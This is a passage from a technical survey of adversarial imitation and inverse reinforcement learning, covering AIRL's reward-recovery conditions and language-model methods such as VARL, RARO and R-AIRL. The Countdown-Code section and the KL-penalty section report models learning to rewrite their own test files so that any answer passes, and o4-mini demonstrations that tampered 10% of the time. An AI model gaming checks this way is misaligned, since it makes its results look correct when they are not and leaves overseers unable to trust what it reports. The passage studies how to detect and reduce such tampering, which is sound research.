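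The ambiguity matters most when the aim is to find out what people want. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that inferred preferences have to be the true ones if the aim is to understand someone's motives, but not if they are only a tool for imitation. They also examine what happens when people aren't soft-optimal. Even if the woman is soft-optimal, we can't tell from her behaviour whether she is better off in A or in B. Being in B is worth 0.76 more to her than being in A under the staying reward, but 9.24 less under the arrival reward, because she has already had the pleasure of arriving.

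We might learn more by asking her to compare pieces of behaviour. If she compared whole paths that start in the same room, her answers couldn't separate these two rewards, because the shaping term adds the same amount to every such path. But Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of short pieces of behaviour, including single steps, can determine the reward for everything possible in the environment. They assume that people are more likely to choose the worse piece when the two are close in value, so the rate of such mistakes reveals how large the difference is. The woman would have to say whether she prefers one step of staying in B or one step of walking into it, without thinking about what comes afterwards.

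## Building the classifier so that a reward can be read out of it

GAIL's discriminator ends training with a D of one half everywhere, so nobody can extract a reward function from it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a small change that keeps the information. A discriminator has to estimate how likely a sample is under the demonstrations relative to the policy. But when the policy is a neural network that assigns probabilities to its own outputs, we already know the policy's half of that ratio. The discriminator can take it as given and learn only the human half:

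D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π).

The log-odds of the discriminator D are f − log π, where f is a function that the discriminator learns and π is the policy's probability of producing the sample. As the policy approaches the demonstrations, the log-odds shrink to zero, but f does not.

In the typo example, the log-odds reward for a typo was +2.3 when the model made typos 1% of the time, +0.7 at 5% and 0 at 10%. The logarithms of those rates are −4.6, −3.0 and −2.3. Adding each logarithm to the corresponding reward gives an f of −2.3 every time, which is the logarithm of the human rate. The f that a perfect discriminator learns therefore stays the same as the policy changes, and Finn and colleagues expected this to make training more stable.

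They applied the formula to whole trajectories (complete sequences of situations and actions) and proved that training then becomes a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method assumes that a demonstrator follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Fitting such a model requires a sum over every possible trajectory, which training estimates from the policy's samples.

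Finn and colleagues presented only the theory. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, the discriminator overfitted to whole trajectories and gave the policy little useful guidance. The method scored 461 on a simulated four-legged "ant", compared with 1,359 for GAIL. Fu and colleagues' own method, AIRL, scored 1,239. It applies the same formula to single steps, so π becomes the probability of one action in one situation.

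At an exact match, D is one half, so exp(f) equals π, and π equals the demonstrator's own probability of taking the action. Therefore

f = log π_human(action | situation).

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this is the soft advantage. Kang stresses that it isn't new information, since we could estimate the same numbers by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action, or by behavioural cloning. They are the log-probabilities that Rawat and Rust called the trivial estimator. An agent that maximises them does whatever the demonstrator did most often.

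### Splitting the score in two

To get a reward out of f, Fu and colleagues gave it a fixed form:

f = g(s) + γ × h(s′) − h(s).

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one and γ is the discount factor. The function g is meant to become the reward, and the other two terms are potential shaping. A discriminator with g alone couldn't match log π_human, which depends on the action, because g depends only on the situation. The term h(s′) adds a dependence on the action, since the action affects s′.

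Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts, and the algorithm records each situation, action and next situation.
2. The discriminator adjusts g and h together to tell these steps from the demonstrator's.
3. Each of the policy's steps earns log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

At the end, the researchers keep g and use it to train a new policy elsewhere.

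Suppose the woman in the two-room example now earns 1 for every step she begins in B, whether she then stays or leaves, and 0 for every step she begins in A. If she acts soft-optimally with a discount factor of 0.9, she chooses B as her next room 71.1% of the time from either room. So f is −0.341 for any move that ends in B and −1.241 for any move that ends in A.

Two moves that start in A have the same g(A) and h(A), so their scores differ only because of where they end. The difference is 0.9 × (h(B) − h(A)) = 0.9, so h is 1 higher in B than in A. Moves into A score the same from both rooms, so g − h is the same in both rooms. This means g is also 1 higher in B, so it matches her true reward up to a constant.

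The general proof works the same way. If the true reward r depends only on the situation and each action has only one possible result, the soft advantage of a step from s to s′ is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the soft-optimal value. At an exact match, this must equal g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) for every possible step. Comparing two steps from the same situation shows that h and V differ by the same amount at both destinations. If chains of such comparisons connect all situations, h is V plus some constant c everywhere, and g must be r + (1 − γ)c.

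Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. But if the policy can end the episode, the constant can recreate the incentives that Kostrikov and colleagues found to prolong the episode or end it early.

### Four conditions

Kang's lecture note isolates four conditions behind this proof and shows that the reward is no longer determined if any one of them fails.

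**The reward depends only on the situation.** If g may also depend on the action, every choice of h has a g that fits. For example, h can be zero everywhere and g the log-probability of the action. The true reward must also depend only on the situation. In the earlier version of the two-room example, the woman earned 1 for staying in B but nothing for leaving it. No state-only reward fits that, so D can't settle at one half.

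The method assumes that each action has only one possible result. When chance affects what happens next, the soft advantage contains the average value of the possible next situations, but f contains h only for the one that occurred, so the two may never match exactly. Even if they match on average, the reward may remain ambiguous. Suppose one action always leads to X, while another leads to Y or Z with equal probability. Raising h by 1 at Y and lowering it by 1 at Z leaves both actions' averages unchanged, so choices between these actions can't rule out the change. Kang notes that a later variant of AIRL replaces h(s′) with an average from a learned model of the environment. This addresses the mismatch but not the ambiguity.

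**The situations are connected and covered.** The worker who always alternates between day and night shifts fails this condition because each shift has only one possible successor, so there are never two destinations to compare. Coverage means that every situation can be reached from some situation. If a task's starting position never recurs, h can take any value there, and g can shift with it.

**The policy matches the demonstrator exactly.** A perfect discriminator's output depends on how often the policy and the demonstrator each reach a situation, as well as on what they do there. AIRL's formula accounts only for what they do there. Suppose the policy reaches some situation three times as often as the demonstrator. The log-odds of every action there then fall by log 3, or 1.10, so g, the recovered reward, is 1.10 too low for that situation, even if the other three conditions hold.

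*Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2020) corrects for this with a separate discriminator that takes only situations as input. AIRL is the special case without this correction. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target using camera images, Uchibe and Doya found the extra discriminator vital when the learner and the demonstrator started from different positions.

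An exact match is also hard to guarantee. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that AIRL may not converge to the global optimum that the proof assumes. Fu and colleagues observed that a reward from the end of training can lose the information that guided earlier policies, which makes it difficult to train a new policy from scratch, so they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. This helps in practice, but the formula still uses the current policy's π, so it is correct only once the policy has almost stopped changing.

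### A disputed repair

Fu and colleagues' version of the connectivity condition is too weak when chance is involved. It links two situations if some third situation can lead to either of them in one step. Suppose a person presses the only button in a room and lands in one of three other rooms at random. The condition links those three rooms, although she never chose between them and we can't tell from her behaviour which she prefers. Cao and colleagues say that Fu and colleagues don't specify exactly what role actions play in the condition, and that it is insufficient on some readings.

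*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a replacement condition, which requires the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of situations. Here P is the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one when the demonstrator is acting, I is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of independent rows. The condition means that if we give each situation a number that equals the average number one step later, all the numbers must be the same.

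The counterexample to the original condition has three situations. The first and third are never left once entered, and the second leads to each of the three with probability one third. All three count as linked, but assigning them the numbers 0, ½ and 1 in order satisfies the averaging rule, so the rank condition fails.

The replacement doesn't work either, because P averages over the demonstrator's actions. Suppose that in the second situation she has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different destination, and picks each a third of the time. P is the same as before, but her choices now reveal how she values the three destinations, and Kang's proof recovers the reward. The rank condition can also hold when the reward is not recoverable. For the worker with alternating shifts, P − I has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its rank is 1, as required, but we can't tell from his behaviour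 whether he prefers days or nights.

The mistake seems to be in the proof, which sets up equations for the difference between the recovered and true rewards, then solves them as though that difference were zero. A sound test has to compare actions with each other. Kang's version requires that if a function of the situation has the same average next value under every action, then that function is constant.

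Researchers rarely know P, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often a random P would satisfy the rank condition. They draw each row uniformly from all possible probability distributions and study the singular values of P − I, whose rank drops by one for each singular value that is zero. They prove that as the number of situations grows, one singular value is zero and all the others approach 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 situations match this result. When they add barriers that make some moves impossible, the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider.

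They conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, not from AIRL's design. This conclusion is too strong, since satisfying the rank condition doesn't guarantee that the reward is recoverable. The random tables are also unlike most environments, because they let one step lead almost anywhere, whereas a step in a maze leads to a neighbouring position.

### Using the reward somewhere else

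This extra work matters because a shaped reward can go wrong in a new environment, as in the locked-door example. Fu and colleagues give a more damaging example with three positions. From S, action *a* leads to A and action *b* leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. Returning from A gives a reward of 1 and returning from B gives −1, so the best policy is to choose *a* every time. If each reward is moved one step earlier, so that *a* gives 1, *b* gives −1 and returning gives 0, the best policy stays the same.

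Then suppose the two actions swap results. An agent with the shifted reward still chooses *a* and collects 1 for it, but *a* now leads to B, so the agent loses 1 per round under the true reward. An agent rewarded for being in A would have switched to *b*.

Fu and colleagues tested this in three settings. The demonstrators were AI policies, and the researchers hid the true reward from the learning algorithm.

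The first test used small random problems with 16 situations and four actions, in which only actions taken from one situation earned a reward. When g could depend only on the situation, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal even after the researchers changed what the actions did. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and a policy trained on it did only slightly better than random.

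The random transitions probably involved chance, in which case this success goes beyond the theorem, which requires each action to have a certain result. The success isn't surprising, though, because comparing four actions in each of 16 situations gives 48 equations for 16 unknown values of h, and with random transitions almost no h except a constant would satisfy them all.

The second setting was a small maze where the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right around it during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With action-dependent rewards, agents tried to follow the old route, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored −29.9. Finn and colleagues' trajectory method scored −40.2 with an action-dependent reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

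In the third, the ant learned to run with four working legs, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The average scores over five runs were as follows.

| Method | Disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| Trajectory method, state-only reward, new policy | −43.4 |
| Trajectory method, action-dependent reward, new policy | −44.8 |
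| GAIL, old policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs. It reached 41% of the score that the true reward produced, while with the alternatives it didn't move forward at all.

The gap between AIRL and GAIL in these tests exaggerates the value of the recovered reward, because GAIL's policy was not retrained on the disabled body, whereas AIRL's reward was used to train a new policy there. The trajectory method is also a weak baseline, since it had already failed on most tasks without transfer. The best evidence comes from the comparison with AIRL using an action-dependent reward, which has the same algorithm and retraining but fails to transfer.

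In the robot tasks, the researchers also restricted g to a linear function, a weighted sum of the inputs that describe the situation. This may have helped AIRL find a simple reward such as forward movement, and it adds another assumption about what the demonstrator wanted.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make imitation worse in the original environment. On a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. The loss was much smaller on three other tasks.

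### Later attempts at transfer

Zhang and colleagues cite three later papers that found poor transfer with AIRL, and attribute this to the use of soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience and gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. They repeated Fu and colleagues' maze and ant tests and added two harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. Transfer was poor when they used SAC inside AIRL, but when they recovered the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, and then trained the new policy with SAC, the results were close to those of SAC trained on the true reward in all five tests.

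They offer two explanations: the bonus for randomness distorts the recovered reward, and reusing old experience makes training noisier. The first fits AIRL's formula well. The −log π term in the reward f − log π is already a bonus for randomness, and SAC adds another, so the policy ends up more random than the demonstrator. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, because PPO and SAC differ in both respects.

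These results support Fu and colleagues' basic finding, but the demonstrators were again trained AI agents. Uchibe and Doya applied their related method to people balancing a pole. It reproduced the people's behaviour better than the methods they compared it with, and they used the inferred rewards to describe how each person achieved the goal. But with people, there is no true reward to check them against.

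### Why text fails the connectivity condition

Language models seem well suited to AIRL at first. They compute the probability of everything they write, so π is available. The situation is the string written so far, and adding a token gives exactly one new string, so the result of each action is certain.

However, the connectivity condition fails for text. "The cat" and "The dog" are linked because both can follow "The", but "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" are not linked because they follow different strings. Every string has only one predecessor, the same string without its last token, so a chain of links can only connect strings that differ in just their last token. Different routes through a maze can lead to the same position, but once two texts differ at some token, adding more tokens cannot make them the same.

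Making the reward depend only on the situation doesn't help either, because the string records every action that produced it. A reward for the string "The cat" can have the same effect as a reward for writing "cat" after "The".

AIRL can therefore split the same discriminator between the reward g and the shaping term h in many ways. With no discounting, one solution sets g to zero for every string and h to the log-probability of the string so far. The difference h(s′) − h(s) is then the log-probability of the next token, as an optimal discriminator requires, but the recovered reward is zero for every text. More human text wouldn't help to choose between the splits, because they all fit equally well.

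A designer can restore connectivity by treating all finished answers as one shared end state. If a writer can stop after any string, that end state is a possible successor of every string and links them all. Only the prompt remains uncovered, which doesn't affect the ranking of answers to it. But this approach assumes, as an anchor of the kind economists use, that stopping leads to the same value whatever the writer has written. No amount of text could disprove this assumption, because under it, for any pattern of writing, some state-only reward will fit. Without discounting, the rewards recovered along an answer add up to its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, the same reward we get by treating the whole answer as a single action.

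## Experiments with language models

A language model that imitates nearly faultless work should, in principle, learn to be correct. The bug-fixing model repaired about half of the faulty programs at the start of training. If every human repair works, then a repair that fails its tests must have come from the model, and a perfect discriminator would give it a D of zero. A working repair that otherwise looked human would get a D of two thirds, because people produce working repairs twice as often as the model does. Training on D alone would then teach the model to write working code without running any tests.

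When Damani and colleagues ran this experiment, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its edits fixed the bug no more often than before. Supervised fine-tuning on the same human repairs had much the same result. Damani and colleagues explain that the size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations, whereas its correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognise working code, its score would have served as a *verifier*, an automatic check of correctness such as a set of unit tests.

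The discriminator in this experiment was fairly weak, though. It was a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model with a classification layer on top, so it had to classify a program without running it or writing out its reasoning. The researchers also paused its training whenever it classified more than 80% of the latest batch correctly, and the whole run was one pass through the data, about 170 steps. A stronger discriminator might have learned more about correctness. Each experiment below raises the same question of whether the discriminator could detect a wrong answer and, if not, what it rewarded instead.

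### Multiplying by a verifier

Damani and colleagues' main method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), uses unit tests rather than the discriminator to check whether a repair works. A repair earns the discriminator's score, D, if it passes all its tests and nothing if it fails any. The discriminator trains only on human repairs and the model's passing repairs, so its training can focus on how people's working repairs differ from the model's.

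On 500 test programs, VARL, which combines unit tests with a discriminator, raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training on the unit tests alone reached about the same accuracy, but that model usually rewrote the program from scratch, despite instructions not to. The discriminator taught the VARL model to fix bugs more as a person would, with edits about as large as human ones.

The typo example shows what this product rewards. People gave tidy correct answers 70% of the time, correct answers with a typo 10% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time. With a verifier that rejects wrong answers, training settles when tidy answers and answers with typos have the same D, which happens when the model produces them in the human ratio of seven to one. The model then gives tidy answers 87.5% of the time, answers with typos 12.5% of the time and no wrong answers. Typos are slightly more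 common than in the human data because the verifier rejects only wrong answers.

Multiplication only works if the discriminator's part of the reward is never negative. If that part were the log-odds, a working repair with D below one half would earn a negative reward, so the model would do better to break the code and earn zero. Using D itself avoids this problem, and its upper limit of one keeps a few unusual samples from dominating an update. With a perfect discriminator, the average D is highest when the two distributions match, and the corresponding measure of mismatch is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence.

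Unit tests can't check stories, so Damani and colleagues replaced the verifier with a judge. They used 25,000 well-rated stories that people had written in response to prompts on Reddit, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compare each of the model's stories with the human story for the same prompt. The model received a reward of D if the judge preferred its story and zero otherwise. For the final evaluation they used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to reduce the chance that the model scored well only because it had learned the first judge's preferences.

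VARL's stories beat the human ones in 22% of comparisons, up from 2%. Training on the judge's verdict alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with any other method. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tone, genre and pacing. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the stories close to that mix, but it raised the win rate only marginally. Most of the improvement in quality therefore came from the judge, as it had from the unit tests in bug fixing.

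In these runs, Gemini summarised each story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator compared the summaries instead of the stories. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length. The model's stories then swung between longer and shorter during training, and the judge rated them lower. Length had also caused most of the damage when Wiliński and colleagues froze their discriminator. Damani and colleagues kept retraining theirs, which stopped the stories from growing without limit but didn't make length a useful feature to imitate.

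Summaries are a good way to hide length from the discriminator, but they also limit what else it can detect. A short plot summary may leave out a contradiction in the fourth paragraph, for example. Choosing a summariser is therefore another way of deciding which parts of human writing the model is rewarded for matching.

### When the model can rewrite the test

In the third experiment, the verifier was faulty. In Countdown-Code, the model must combine three or four integers to reach a target number. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It is supposed to return the test unchanged, but during training the reward came from running the solution against whatever test file the model returned. A model could therefore earn full reward by rewriting the test so that any solution passed.

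The demonstrations here came from another AI, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of the 15,000 involved tampering with the test. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these demonstrations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They measured tampering by counting how many more answers passed the model's own test than passed the genuine one.

When the test result was the only reward, the model soon stopped doing arithmetic and tampered with the test file almost every time. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a model trained on the genuine test, with a final tampering rate of about 1%. Training with the discriminator alone also kept tampering low but hardly improved accuracy. The discriminator could detect a changed test file much more easily than a subtle bug, because the original file was in the prompt.

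Tampering was briefly common around step 30. Damani and colleagues suggest that it declined because the discriminator had learned to treat it as a sign of machine output. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If half of the model's passing answers tampered, a perfect discriminator would give those answers a D of 0.17 and honest ones 0.64, so training would quickly make tampering rarer.

By the same arithmetic, though, tampering should have settled near 10%. If 10% of the passing demonstrations tamper but fewer than 2% of the model's passing answers do, tampering gets a D of about 0.86 and honest answers only 0.48. A perfect discriminator would then push the model to tamper more, but this didn't happen in the real training. The discriminator may have kept treating tampering as typical of the model, because half of its machine-made examples were sampled at random from all the passing answers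 so far, including those from the outbreak. Reinforcement learning also has little chance to reward an answer that the model hardly ever tries. The run lasted only about 120 steps, and a longer one might have drifted back towards the demonstrator's rate.

Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them made little difference to bug fixing, but it mattered on Countdown-Code. When the model can't solve a puzzle, tampering earns 1 from the faulty verifier even if the discriminator gives it zero, while an honest failure earns only its discriminator score, perhaps one half. Addition therefore favors tampering. Under multiplication, both earn close to zero, so the model can earn a high reward only by solving the puzzle honestly.

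*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2026), which Damani and colleagues call the closest work to theirs, also combines a verifier with a continually retrained discriminator. Its discriminator judges whether each reasoning step is sound, which gives the model more detailed feedback on correctness, whereas VARL's discriminator adds a preference for answers that resemble the demonstrations.

#### Why a KL penalty was not enough

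Damani and colleagues also tested the usual way of keeping a model close to human examples, which is to fine-tune on them and then penalise the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. On Countdown-Code, tampering stayed above 96% with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In story writing, larger weights kept the stories closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate, and even the largest weight didn't bring them as close as VARL did.

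They think the penalty failed because it works token by token, while tampering is a property of the whole answer. This explanation is doubtful, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. The penalty's weights may have been too small. If the fine-tuned model tampers 10% of the time, a model that always tampers has a KL divergence from it of at least log 10, or 2.3. If the two models tamper in the same way, the divergence is exactly 2.3, and the largest weight turns it into a penalty of 0.023. Passing every test instead of roughly 30% of them raises the reward by 0.7.

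A much larger weight might therefore have prevented tampering, but it would also have slowed honest learning. The rarer a behaviour was in the fine-tuned model, the more the penalty discourages it, and correct answers to hard puzzles may have been rarer than tampering. VARL's discriminator avoids this problem because it compares the model with the demonstrations, where correct answers are common.

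### A critic that checks the work

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov had more success without a verifier in the 2026 version of *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), gives the discriminator, which they call a critic, two advantages that the bug-fixing discriminator lacked. It reasons in writing before it decides, and it sees the model's answer beside the demonstrator's answer to the same question. The same language model writes the answers and, as the critic, compares them.

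The critic picks the better answer or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks, it receives a reward of 1 for picking the demonstrator's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the model's. It should therefore pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure that the answer is the demonstrator's. The model receives 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

A critic that judges which answer is *better* can find faults using what the underlying language model learned about arithmetic and poetry before this training. Training still rewards the critic for choosing the demonstrator's answer, even when the model's answer is better. So its knowledge of quality is useful as long as the demonstrator's answers are usually better than the model's.

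The first four rows of the table show accuracy, and the last shows how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the published one.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised copying | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
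| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None exists |

In this Countdown task, the model must write an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. The demonstrations came from GPT-5. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and its reference answers served as the demonstrations. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote the prompts for them.

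On Countdown, the model learned to work through combinations one after another, noting when a result was too high and trying again, although its training data contained questions and answers with no reasoning. Its accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning it could write, from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. Accuracy with supervised copying stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. The critic was given only final answers, so the most plausible explanation is that searching produced more correct answers, which received more reward.

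Checking a Countdown expression takes one short calculation, which even a small model can usually do. DeepMath is harder to check. At the same model size, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from training with a verifier on Countdown, but only 55% on DeepMath. We would expect this gap if the model learns correctness only as far as the critic can detect errors.

#### How much the reference answer helps

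On DeepMath, RARO's critic has an advantage that weakens the claim that the method does without a verifier. Each problem has one right answer, and the critic's input contains it. If the model's answer matches the demonstrator's, the critic can't distinguish them and should return a tie. If they differ, the model's answer is probably wrong. Many verifiers also compare an answer with a known correct one, but the critic has to learn to do this without being told that the demonstrator's answer is the standard.

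The critic seems to have learned this imperfectly. With the small model, it declared ties in about 70% of comparisons, although the model answered only 41.3% of test problems correctly. Unless the model did far better on the training problems, the critic must often have treated a wrong answer as equal to the right one.

Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to test how much each contributes, using DeepMath and the smallest model. Without written reasoning, the critic ended up declaring a tie every time. This makes sense because a tie earns it 0.55, while a blind guess earns 0.5 on average. When every comparison is a tie, all of the model's answers earn the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. The best checkpoint of that run scored 35.9%, about the same as supervised copying. A critic that judged single answers reached 36.9%, and one that could not declare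 a tie reached 38.6%. Each score has a margin of about two points, so the smaller differences among these versions could be noise, but the complete method did clearly better than the version without reasoning.

The critic also appears to recognise correct work when it has no reference answer. After training, Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to choose one through a knockout tournament. All 16 came from the model, so the critic couldn't choose by spotting the demonstrator. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4% on DeepMath, and a tournament on Countdown raised it from 54.4% to 75.0%.

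The tournament improved poetry much less. The largest model's win rate stayed at 25.0%, though GPT-5's separate ratings of its poems rose slightly, from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Either the model's poems already reflected what the critic had learned, or the critic couldn't identify the poems that GPT-5 would prefer. The rewards for poetry also oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues say it is unclear whether this reflects instability or switching between equally good styles.

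Style is much of the task in poetry, so it is hard to tell whether the poetry model learned the task or the style. The improvement over supervised copying, from 5.9% to 25.0%, is large for a test of 256 poems. But GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the results, and Cai and colleagues instructed it to consider both literary quality and how well a poem followed its prompt, so a model could score higher by following prompts more closely without writing better verse.

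### Labelling reasoning by its answer

Another way to make a discriminator respond to correctness is to change the labels. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier to score *reasoning traces*, the steps a model writes before its final answer. They argue that if all the expert's traces are labeled positive and all the model's are labeled negative, the classifier will mostly learn the expert's style.

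Their method, R-AIRL, therefore counts one of the model's own traces as positive if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. The negatives are traces with a different answer and expert traces that the researchers have deliberately spoiled, for example by changing a number or swapping a plus sign for a minus. Both the model's and the expert's writing now appear among the positives and the negatives, so neither style is a reliable clue.

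They tested the effect of these labels with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions. The last column gives the chance that the classifier scores a correct trace above an incorrect one; guessing would give 50%.

| How the researchers labelled the traces | Model's accuracy | Correct trace scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| No use of answer agreement | 31% | 62% |
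| By agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | 77% |
| The same, plus traces with changed numbers | 58% | 78% |
| The same, plus traces with swapped numbers | 56% | 84% |
| The same, plus traces with changed symbols | 56% | 85% |

Changing the labels accounts for almost all of the model's improvement. It raised the correlation between a trace's reward and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and the spoiled traces raised it further, to 0.54. The spoiled traces also helped reduce the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. They made the classifier better at choosing among finished answers but did little for the model's own accuracy.

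This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary imitation reward favours style when the labels allow it. But R-AIRL achieved its gain by scoring traces on whether they were right instead of whether they came from the expert. On GSM8K, a verifier would also check the final answer against the expert's, so Fanconi and colleagues' claim to need only demonstrations is true in a narrow sense. The demonstrations must include a final answer that a program can compare, which a bug fix or a poem doesn't have.

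R-AIRL is also less closely related to AIRL than its name implies. Its reward is the log-odds of an ordinary classifier, without the separate reward and shaping terms that AIRL needs to recover a reward function. The classifier has learned to predict whether reasoning will lead to the expert's answer, and AIRL's theory does not show that this is what the expert valued.

In the main experiments, Fanconi and colleagues compared rewarding every token, every fifteenth token and only the last token. Rewarding only the last token worked best overall. On GSM8K, it reached 85.8% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 70.1% for supervised copying and 89.0% with a verifier. Results with two other models were similar. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult science and general-knowledge questions, and on a set of medical exam questions, it beat supervised copying in four of six cases. The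 gains were at most 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Language models produced the demonstrations for those two sets.

In one case, rewarding every token left the 7-billion-parameter model with a score of only 38.4% on GSM8K. When every token is rewarded, a mistake by the classifier affects the reward at every step. Fanconi and colleagues warn that the learned reward can rise, and the classifier's accuracy can fall towards 50%, without the model's answers improving. As with the Klask policy, an accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the model matches the data.

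#### Finding the mistake in a solution

A reward for each step could also show where reasoning goes wrong. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With a Llama model and a reward for every token, the sharpest drop came within one token of the change in 65.8% of cases, about 54 percentage points above chance.

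This result is good, but the test was favourable to the classifier, which had trained on solutions spoiled in much the same ways. It may have learned to recognise a number that doesn't fit the sentence around it. Natural errors are often harder to detect from a single sentence. For example, a student who divides by the number of days when the question asks about weeks can make no visible slip in any later line. Fanconi and colleagues show examples where the reward also falls at a natural mistake, but they don't measure how often this happens.

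The classifier was also useful for choosing answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 traces beat a random choice from the same 16 in 26 of 27 combinations of model, task and reward spacing. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the model that had scored only 38.4%. A classifier trained on one set of questions also helped to choose answers to another set. It would probably have helped less there if it had learned only the writing style of the first set's demonstrations.

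### Imitating a stronger model

In distillation, a student can often raise its score by copying either the teacher's knowledge or its manner. Ye and colleagues report that GAD, their method that uses a retrained discriminator, consistently beats fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and that the best students rival the teacher. On their main test, though, one student scored only 1.6 points higher with GAD than with fine-tuning.

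GAD starts with a student that can already copy the teacher, so the discriminator is trained to detect the differences that remain. Some may be errors and others habits of phrasing, and a single overall score can't separate the two. A gain on tasks with checkable answers would be better evidence that the student had learned more than the teacher's style.

Another distillation method, ROPD, makes the standard explicit. According to *TAD* (2026), a paper on distilling robot policies, ROPD uses the differences between the teacher's and student's answers to write a list of criteria for each prompt, then scores the student against that list. If the list said that an answer should mention a drug's side effects, a student couldn't meet that criterion by adopting the teacher's tone. A person can also read the list and remove a criterion that concerns only style, which is much harder to do with a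 discriminator's weights. But the method still depends on a language model noticing the right differences.

### Matching fixed features

A third group dropped the discriminator. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model so that its complete answers have the same feature statistics as the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues describe it as matching whole answers without a verifier, using a representation that stays fixed throughout training.

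The idea resembles Abbeel and Ng's work on driving, in which the policy had to match the driver's average on a list of features. A fixed list removes one source of instability, because the standard doesn't change whenever the model does. It also prevents the training from turning to a new shortcut, such as length, halfway through. If the list doesn't include length or any feature that varies with it, the model gains nothing by writing stories as long as a person's.

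Damani and colleagues consider the fixed list a limitation, since a discriminator can pick up differences that nobody listed in advance. Their experiments give reasons for and against this view. The discriminator caught tampering without anyone telling it to look at the test file, but with full stories it relied on length. In bug fixing, it could have picked up the most important difference, between working and broken code, but the model's accuracy did not change. A fixed set of features would have the same problem if none of them distinguished a program that works from one that only looks as though it should.

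## Human mistakes in the data

In most of these experiments the demonstrations were nearly always right, so a model that learned to resemble them would also have learned to be correct. Ordinary records of human behaviour contain mistakes, and a policy that matches them exactly makes each mistake as often as people do, as happened with the typos.

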